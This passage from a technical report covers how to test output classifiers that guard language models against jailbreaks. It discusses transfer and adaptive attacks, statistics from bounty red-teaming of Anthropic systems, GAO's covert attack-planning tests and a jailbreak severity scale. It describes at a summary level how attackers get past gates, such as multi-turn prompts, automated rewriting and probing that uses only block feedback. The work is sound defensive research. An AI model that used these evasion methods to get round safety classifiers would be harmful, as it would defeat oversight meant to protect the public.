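The multi-turn conversations may have gotten through so easily because the final answer makes sense only in light of earlier turns. A lenient judge may also have inflated the count. Zhang and colleagues report no baseline, so it's unclear how much of each transfer rate in the table is due to the attacks.

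The guards' settings also affect these results. On four sets of harmless prompts, their average false positive rates were between 0.25% and 0.8%, far below the 15% in the FAR.AI study. Llama Guard had the lowest rate and also let through more harmful answers than any other guard. A stricter threshold might have caught some of them.

The paper also reports the share of attack prompts that each guard allowed, and it treats a high share as a weakness. Llama Guard allowed an average of 98% when it checked responses, but Llama-3 had refused most of these prompts, and an output gate should let refusals through. An output gate should therefore be judged by the harmful answers it releases, not by the share of prompts it allows.

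Zhang and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks, which could react to the guard. With GuardReasoner checking responses, one attack's success rate fell from 49% to 3%, while another's fell only from 91% to 76%. These aren't transfer rates, because the attacker had feedback. The results do show that adaptive attacks vary widely in strength, so stopping one is little evidence that a guard will stop another.

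### A lower bound from an attack that rewrites itself

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, tested guards around Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmful requests. The model refused every request when it was worded plainly. An automated attack, in which a second language model rewrites the request over several rounds, succeeded on 88% of requests with no guard and on more than 50% with either OpenAI's moderation classifier or Llama Guard 3.

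The pass-through ratio is therefore at least 57% (50 / 88) for both guards. It isn't a transfer rate, because the OpenAI classifier checked requests as well as responses, so its result includes the effect of an input filter. The rewriting model may also have learned from blocked attempts, which would make the attack adaptive. The result does show that adding either guard would not have stopped most of the attack's successes. The OpenAI classifier also made the system refuse noticeably more harmless requests.

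Weak gates miss many harmful answers with or without a jailbreak. In the November 2026 layered-defence study, self-review missed more than half of the harmful answers that Qwen and Llama gave to plain requests.

### Transfer between primary models

Xu and colleagues define the usual measures of transfer from one chatbot to another. If prompts developed on a source model succeed there at a rate α, and succeed on a target model at a rate η, the transfer ratio is

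γ = η / α.

An attack that works 80% of the time on the source and 60% on the target has a ratio of 0.75. They also propose an index of how concentrated an attack's success is across N models:

C = Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)².

The index is 1 if the attack works on only one model, and 1/N if it works equally well on all of them.

Luo and Han's first round of tests provides some numbers for checking this. They used one attack whose prompts other people had prepared with access to an open model's internals, and a second that used a fixed disguise and needed no such access.

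| Target model | Attack prepared on open models | Attack with a fixed disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 42% | 97% |
| Llama 3 | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 60% |
| Concentration index | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The fixed disguise has an index very near the minimum of 1/6, so it works almost everywhere. On Claude Sonnet 4, the second attack did worse than simply repeating the plain requests 15 times, which succeeded on 5% of them. The two columns allowed different numbers of attempts per request, 15 and 36, which somewhat favours the second attack.

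None of this work tests a gate, so it can't be used to estimate, or even bound, how often attacks get past one. The fixed disguise gets harmful answers out of all six models, but the success rates don't measure whether those answers are disguised too, and an output gate's verdict could depend on that.

The results do help an operator who is thinking about changing the primary model. An attack with a low index will probably work on the new model too, so the gate will still have to screen the responses that the attack produces.

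Xu and colleagues use another measure, the defence success rate ν = (α − α_d) / α, where α is the attack's success rate without the defence and α_d is its success rate with it. The pass-through ratio is then 1 − ν. But in their tests the attacker refines each prompt using feedback from the defended system, so the figure describes an adaptive attack.

### What evasion costs the attacker

An attack that gets past a gate may also make the model's answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a science test, disguise cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other.

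The drop is larger when measured against guessing, which gets 25% because each question has four options. The model's lead over guessing fell from 49.2 percentage points to 24 under the first attack, a loss of about half, and to 7.3 under the second, a loss of about 85%. The losses also compound if an attacker needs several correct answers. The chance of getting five independent questions of this difficulty all right would be about 22% without an attack, 2.8% under the first attack and 0.4% under the second.

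That arithmetic is only an illustration, because steps in a real procedure are rarely independent and may be easier than these questions. An attacker can also repeat a question and compare the answers, or check them against other sources. The test did not include a gate, so it does not provide a transfer rate.

McKenzie and colleagues found that the version of their attack that got past the guards succeeded less often on the unguarded model than the original version did, because the parts aimed at the guards interfered with getting a useful answer. A gate can therefore make attacks on the model less reliable even when it fails to block them.

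Then there is the attacker's time. Cunningham and colleagues' red-teaming of separate classifiers and an exchange gate gives some idea of it.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange gate |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious weaknesses | 13 | 2 |
| Attacks that got answers to all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find one | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |

To count in the third row, an answer had to be at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The exchange gate did better in every row, but the numbers are very small. If the two systems had been equally weak per query, the exchange gate would still have had two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses about a quarter of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, and because the attacks were adaptive, the results don't give a transfer rate.

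### Do model-only attacks fail at a good gate?

Output gates often stop attacks that get past the model when the gate is strong and the request is clearly harmful. The prompted Gemma 2 system completely stopped three such attacks on ClearHarm, and WildGuard and GuardReasoner each stopped more than 90% of the harmful answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to prompts from the internet. But Llama Guard let through about half of Vicuna's answers to a tuned attack, and every guard in the multi-turn test on Llama-3 let through at least three quarters of the answers.

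The claim that model-only attacks fail against a good gate can also be circular, if "good" just means that the gate stopped those attacks. Gemma 2 was ranked the strongest guard because it stopped the same attacks that are now cited as evidence. The claim is useful only if an operator can identify a good gate beforehand, using a different test, and then find that model-only attacks fail against it. Choosing a guard by reputation wouldn't have worked here, since a chat model with a careful prompt beat four published guard models.

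Even a transfer rate of zero would be little evidence that a gate can stop an attacker who can practise on it. An attacker who practises only on the model keeps whatever makes the model comply and learns nothing about the gate's mistakes. If the gate misses 2% of harmful answers, this attacker gets 2% through by luck, while an attacker who finds out which answers passed can concentrate on that 2%. This is how the Gemma 2 system could stop every persuasion attack on ClearHarm and then fail on most of the same requests when the attacker could practise on the gate.

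The attacker also doesn't need much feedback. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an automated attack that succeeded against deployed classifiers using only whether each query was blocked. Anyone with an account can get this information if the service shows when it blocks a query.

A low transfer rate is still useful, because many attackers copy a jailbreak from the internet and never refine it against the gate. The operator can use the rate to predict how well the gate will stop these attackers, but it is not an upper bound on the success of a more patient attacker who does refine attacks against the gate.

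## How to test a gate and each new version of it

An operator needs to know more than the transfer rate, including how well the gate resists an attacker who practises on it and whether it works properly once engineers connect it to the rest of the system. Five tests, run roughly in order of the resources they require, can answer these questions.

| Test | What the testers do | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
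|---|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | Score labelled harmful and harmless responses | The miss rate for each kind of harm at a chosen false positive rate | Which kinds of harm this model produces |
| Model alone | Attack the safety-trained model with the gate off, and store every exchange | How often the model fails, and what its failures look like | Whether the gate catches them |
| Replay | Run the stored harmful responses through the gate | The transfer rate | Faults in the live service |
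| Whole system | Repeat the same model-only attacks with every layer on | Whether the layers work together | Attackers who learn from being blocked |
| Adaptive red-teaming | Authorised people attack the running system and adjust to its reactions | How much effort a bypass takes | People with more skill, time or better tools |

Testers should store each request with its response so that they can replay both to an exchange gate. To test a probe, they can recompute the activations by running the stored text through the same model.

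Replay takes little compute because the model's responses are already written, so testers can try a dozen candidate gates on the same 500 failures. But it can't reveal faults in the service around the gate. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier doesn't help if the service doesn't act on its output.

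Comparing the replay with the whole-system test helps find such bugs. Suppose 10,000 attacks on the model alone produce 500 harmful responses, and the gate passes 30 of them in the replay. With every layer on, the testers should expect about 30 harmful responses to get through, or fewer if the input filter stops some attacks. The model words its answers differently each time, so 22 or 40 would also be normal. If 90 get through, the cause is probably outside the classifier. The service may be using an old threshold, or skipping the gate for one type of request.

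Abbas and colleagues point out that a checker may score well overall and still miss the few errors that lead to irreversible actions. They recommend that tests of the whole system include attacks, unfamiliar material and a separate group of severe cases. They report no experiments on this, but the large differences between guards on different attacks support the advice.

### Making results comparable

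Testers should set all the gates they compare to the same false positive rate before counting misses. That rate applies only to the harmless exchanges used to set it. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but on Anthropic's own traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Some of the gap between those last two rates may come from differences in the traffic, since the systems guarded different models.

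A better check is a shadow deployment, in which the new gate scores real traffic but its verdicts have no effect. Anthropic ran its newest system this way for a month. The sample has to be large because flags are rare. At a flag rate of 0.05%, 5,000 exchanges should contain two or three flags, while 100,000 should contain about 50, enough to estimate the rate at roughly 0.04% to 0.07%. Some flags will be real attacks, so the false positive rate is a little lower than the flag rate.

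If one red-teamer's attempts are in both the training data and the test data, the gate may do well just by recognising that person's style. For their tests on stored jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues used only exchanges from people whose attempts had never been used to train the classifier. Splitting the data by attempt instead of by person would have put near copies in both sets.

The harm judge has to be separate from the gate, and it should grade the text that users receive. In the stored-jailbreak tests, the judge graded each complete response, and an attack counted as stopped if the gate flagged it at any point. But if a streaming gate fires on the last line, the user already has nearly all the instructions. The researchers acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed. A stricter test would cut each response off where the gate fired and grade the text before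 that point.

### Scoring by what the attacker gains

An answer can be harmful and detailed but no more useful than a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should measure harmful capability uplift, how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Measuring this properly requires comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it.

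Operators can't run a study like that for every gate version. Anthropic's red-teaming uses a quicker substitute. A language model turns an unguarded model's answers into a marking scheme for each question, and an attack counts as a bypass only if the answer it gets earns at least half the unguarded model's marks. This measures how much detail gets past the safeguards, which is related to uplift but not the same.

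*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses the attacker's time to connect red-teaming to uplift. If the total time needed to get a given number of harmful requests past the safeguards is greater than the time the answers save, the attacker would do better without the model.

Suppose a project needs 20 answers that would together save 150 hours. If each answer requires a new bypass that takes 10 hours, E(20) = 200 hours and the attacker loses 50. If a universal jailbreak takes 60 hours to find and then half an hour per question, E(20) = 70 hours and the attacker gains 80. Once somebody posts that jailbreak online, the next attacker doesn't need to spend the 60 hours. The calculation assumes that the attacker could finish the project without the model, so hours saved are the wrong measure for a novice who couldn't.

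### What to repeat after a change

| What changed | Gate alone | Model alone | Replay | Whole system | Adaptive red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | Apply the new threshold to stored scores | Keep old results | Apply the new threshold to stored scores | Short check | Repeat if the gate now blocks less |
| Weights or policy of a text gate | Repeat | Keep old results | Repeat on the stored responses | Repeat | Repeat, starting with known bypasses |
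| Primary model, with the same text gate | Add harmless responses from the new model | Repeat | Repeat on the new failures | Repeat | Repeat |
| Primary model, with a probe | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Text gate and primary model | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat with old and new versions of both | Repeat | Repeat |

Stored scores are enough to test a threshold change only if every stage scored every exchange. If the operator of a two-stage system lowers the probe's threshold, the probe escalates more exchanges to the larger classifier, which has to score them for the first time.

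When only the gate changes, testers should run both versions on the same stored failures and compare the verdicts response by response, which gives stronger evidence than comparing totals. Suppose the old version misses 25 of 500 and the new one misses 15. If these counts came from two separate samples, a gap this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time even if the versions were equally good. Now suppose both versions ran on the same 500 responses, and the new one caught 15 of the old one's misses but missed 5 that the old one had caught. If the versions were equally good, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

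Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on one permanent set of cases and one fresh set that differs from earlier traffic. The permanent set catches old attacks that have started working again. But developers who keep choosing the version with the best score on that set will gradually fit the gate to it, so they need the fresh set too.

If the gate and the model both change, testers can run both gate versions on both models' failures. Here are some invented miss rates:

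| | Old model's failures | New model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Old gate | 5% | 12% |
| New gate | 3% | 9% |

After this launch the miss rate rises from 5% to 9% because the new model's failures are harder to catch. Restoring the old gate would be a mistake, since the new gate is better on both models. Users may be safer than before despite the higher miss rate. If the old model failed 400 times in 10,000 attacks and the new one fails 100 times, the number of harmful responses released falls from 20 to 9.

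### Red-teaming four Anthropic systems

Cunningham and colleagues published counts from adaptive red-teaming of four successive systems. Through a bounty programme, they paid outsiders to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if, on more than five of the eight questions, it got an answer with at least half the unguarded model's score.

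A count of rare events varies by chance. If the expected number is μ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of observing exactly k:

P(k) = e^(−μ) · μᵏ / k!

A 95% interval contains the values of μ that give at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low or lower. If one vulnerability is found, the interval for μ runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing both ends by the number of queries gives an interval for the rate.

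| System | Model it guarded | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.00 to 3.20 |
| Single exchange gate | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.11 to 3.20 |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.29 to 2.05 |
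| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.81 |

The newest system has the lowest rate, but all four intervals overlap. A true rate of 1.5 per 100,000 would fit every row.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that the systems are equally good. The oldest system had 13 vulnerabilities and the newest had one, but if they had been equally weak per query, the newest would have had one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time. The three later systems were all exchange gates, which read requests and responses together, and they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four systems had been equally weak, the oldest would have had 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that exchange gates helped, though the systems were grouped after the results were known. The counts can't establish that the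 newest system is better than the two before it.

These intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat every query as an independent trial. One red-teamer may send thousands of variations on a single idea, learning from each reply, and can use one vulnerability to look for another. Hours of work would be a more natural unit, and the team estimates that people spent 1,736 hours attacking the newest system.

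Even the number of queries depends partly on the gate. Anthropic counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused by the classifiers, to exclude people using the free access for something else. This filter is reasonable, but with a more lenient gate it would exclude more people and make the total smaller.

Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions and marking schemes to practise with. It also raised the top bounty to $35,000 and shifted rewards away from attacks that answered fewer questions. The practice material probably made the later red-teamers more effective, but the new rewards may have discouraged them from submitting partial successes, so the changes could have raised or lowered the count. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference in guarded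 models had little effect on the comparison of the first two systems, because earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifier.

The third system best shows why a bounty alone is not a sufficient test. Nobody in the bounty programme found a single attack that drew detailed enough answers to all eight questions, but experts outside it did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. The newest system's bounty also has no known universal jailbreak, but one may still exist.

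Operators can calculate in advance how much testing they need. To show with 95% confidence that the vulnerability rate is below 1 per 100,000 queries, they need about 300,000 queries that find nothing, because at a rate of exactly 1 per 100,000, that many queries would find nothing only about 5% of the time (e⁻³). The newest system received 198,000 queries, which would have shown only that the rate was below about 1.5 per 100,000 even if nobody had found a vulnerability.

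### What the covert GAO tests prove

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). GAO randomly assigned each service to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The testers' prompts triggered safeguards on every service, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but the testers got around them with common techniques.

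The GAO tests are strong evidence that each service as a whole could fail. They covered account suspensions, which a laboratory test of a gate leaves out, and one success proves that a way through existed. But according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO tested each service only once and didn't disclose which service produced which plan. One success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate from 2.5% to 100%, so the tests can't be used to rank the companies.

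The tests don't show which layer failed either, because outside testers see only a refusal or an answer. There may have been no gate for that subject. The new classifiers that Anthropic launched with Fable 5 that June covered four areas, which don't obviously include conventional bombs or shooting at substations. A gate may also have scored the plan too low or flagged it too late, or the testers may have collected the plan in pieces that were harmless on their own.

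A company could find out why the plan got through by replaying the stored exchanges through the gate version that was running that day. If the gate blocks the plan in the replay, the fault is probably in delivery or routing. If the gate passes it, the company needs to check the training data, the policy or the threshold. This works only if the company logged the gate version. The four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests, but only repeating the tests could show whether the same approach still works.

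GAO also noted that the information wasn't new. The services combined it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. Under the uplift definition, that speedup counts as harm, even though a judge checking each fact against public sources might have scored the answers as harmless.

### When a bypass requires a new gate version

Retraining a gate after every reported bypass would be expensive, and each new version might block more harmless work. Anthropic has drafted a scale for deciding how serious a cybersecurity jailbreak is, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score four axes:

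| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

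If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, no quick fix exists, or the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another open finding.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour scores zero for capability gain.

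Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how to respond to a jailbreak, and promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe ones. The draft doesn't say which level requires a new classifier. A sensible rule would be to tighten the threshold immediately for a high or critical bypass and retrain afterwards, and to add a low-severity bypass to the data for the next scheduled training run. An operator should first confirm that the gate was at fault, since retraining won't fix a delivery bug.

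The severity of a bypass won't be the only consideration in deciding whether to retrain a gate. By Anthropic's account, the bypass in Amazon's June report would score at or near zero for capability gain, but Anthropic retrained the gate while a government order kept the model offline.

The scale has two weaknesses as a guide to when to act. Discoverability can jump from zero to the maximum overnight if the person who reported a bypass publishes it, so secrecy is a poor reason to postpone a fix. Also, because the scores are added, a dangerous technique can get a moderate total if it is secret and difficult. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a technique with scores of 4, 4, 0 and 0 gets the same total as one that scores 2 on everything. Reviewers can reduce this problem by raising the level.

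### What official guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The evidence can come from red-teaming the whole system or single components, and third parties should gather or assess it. The institute recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were good enough at launch. An operator could still release an untested gate between scheduled reviews, so operators should also test each new version.

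The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses setting thresholds on safeguard measurements, so that the results can determine whether a developer deploys a system. Setting the thresholds before testing also makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to do a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market and again under certain conditions later. They also agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose. They don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, which is consistent with keeping old results when only one component changes.

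CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the later trigger as a significant update of an existing model. Retraining a gate doesn't change the model, but according to the code's recitals, companies should consider the surrounding software because it can affect how well safety measures work. A gate update that greatly weakened protection should therefore prompt a new assessment, while a small threshold change probably wouldn't. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies must update a model's safety report as risks change. The code also requires a version number and a changelog for updates to a company's safety framework, the document that describes how it manages risk. Companies would do well to keep version numbers and changelogs for their gates too.

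In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and safeguards in cooperation with their developers. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June update, which is the right comparison for a new gate version. Anthropic has promised to share the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks with the government for independent testing. That promise doesn't clearly cover routine updates, such as the narrower biology gate in August.

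Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the US government has extended its testing of unreleased models to those three companies. Access to the model alone isn't enough to test each layer separately. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave UK testers safeguard prototypes, models without guardrails, and access to its internal monitoring models. This is close to what the first three tests in the sequence require. Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to its classifier system.

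### A release checklist

An item rests on evidence if published results have shown the problem it is meant to prevent, and on engineering judgement if there are good reasons for it but no published test of how much it helps.

| Before release | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give the gate an identifier that covers its weights, policy, thresholds and routing | Judgement | Without one, nobody can match a test result to the gate in service |
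| Set the limits for misses and false positives before testing | Judgement | Prevents people from adjusting the limits to fit the results |
| Measure misses on this model's own failures | Evidence | WildGuard passed 27% of one model's harmful answers and 8% of another's under the same attack |
| Measure false positives on real traffic in a shadow deployment | Evidence | Two systems with equal refusal rates on WildChat had different rates in production |
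| Keep some red-teamers' work out of training | Judgement | Prevents the gate from passing by recognising people's habits |
| Use a separate harm judge and check its labels | Evidence | Some judges overestimated attack success by 27% on average |
| Replay old bypasses and a fresh set of attacks | Judgement | A fix for one attack may reopen the way for another |
| Test the whole service, including what users receive after a block | Evidence | Infrastructure bugs have acted as jailbreaks |
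| Include outside experts with automated tools in adaptive red-teaming | Evidence | They found universal jailbreaks that a bounty programme had missed |
| Decide how many hours or queries of red-teaming are enough | Judgement | Statistics can give a minimum, but attempts aren't independent |
| Test the older gate version that would replace this one in an emergency | Judgement | The older version may never have run with the current model |
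| Agree which severity level triggers a tighter threshold or retraining | Judgement | Anthropic's scale is still a draft and doesn't set this rule |
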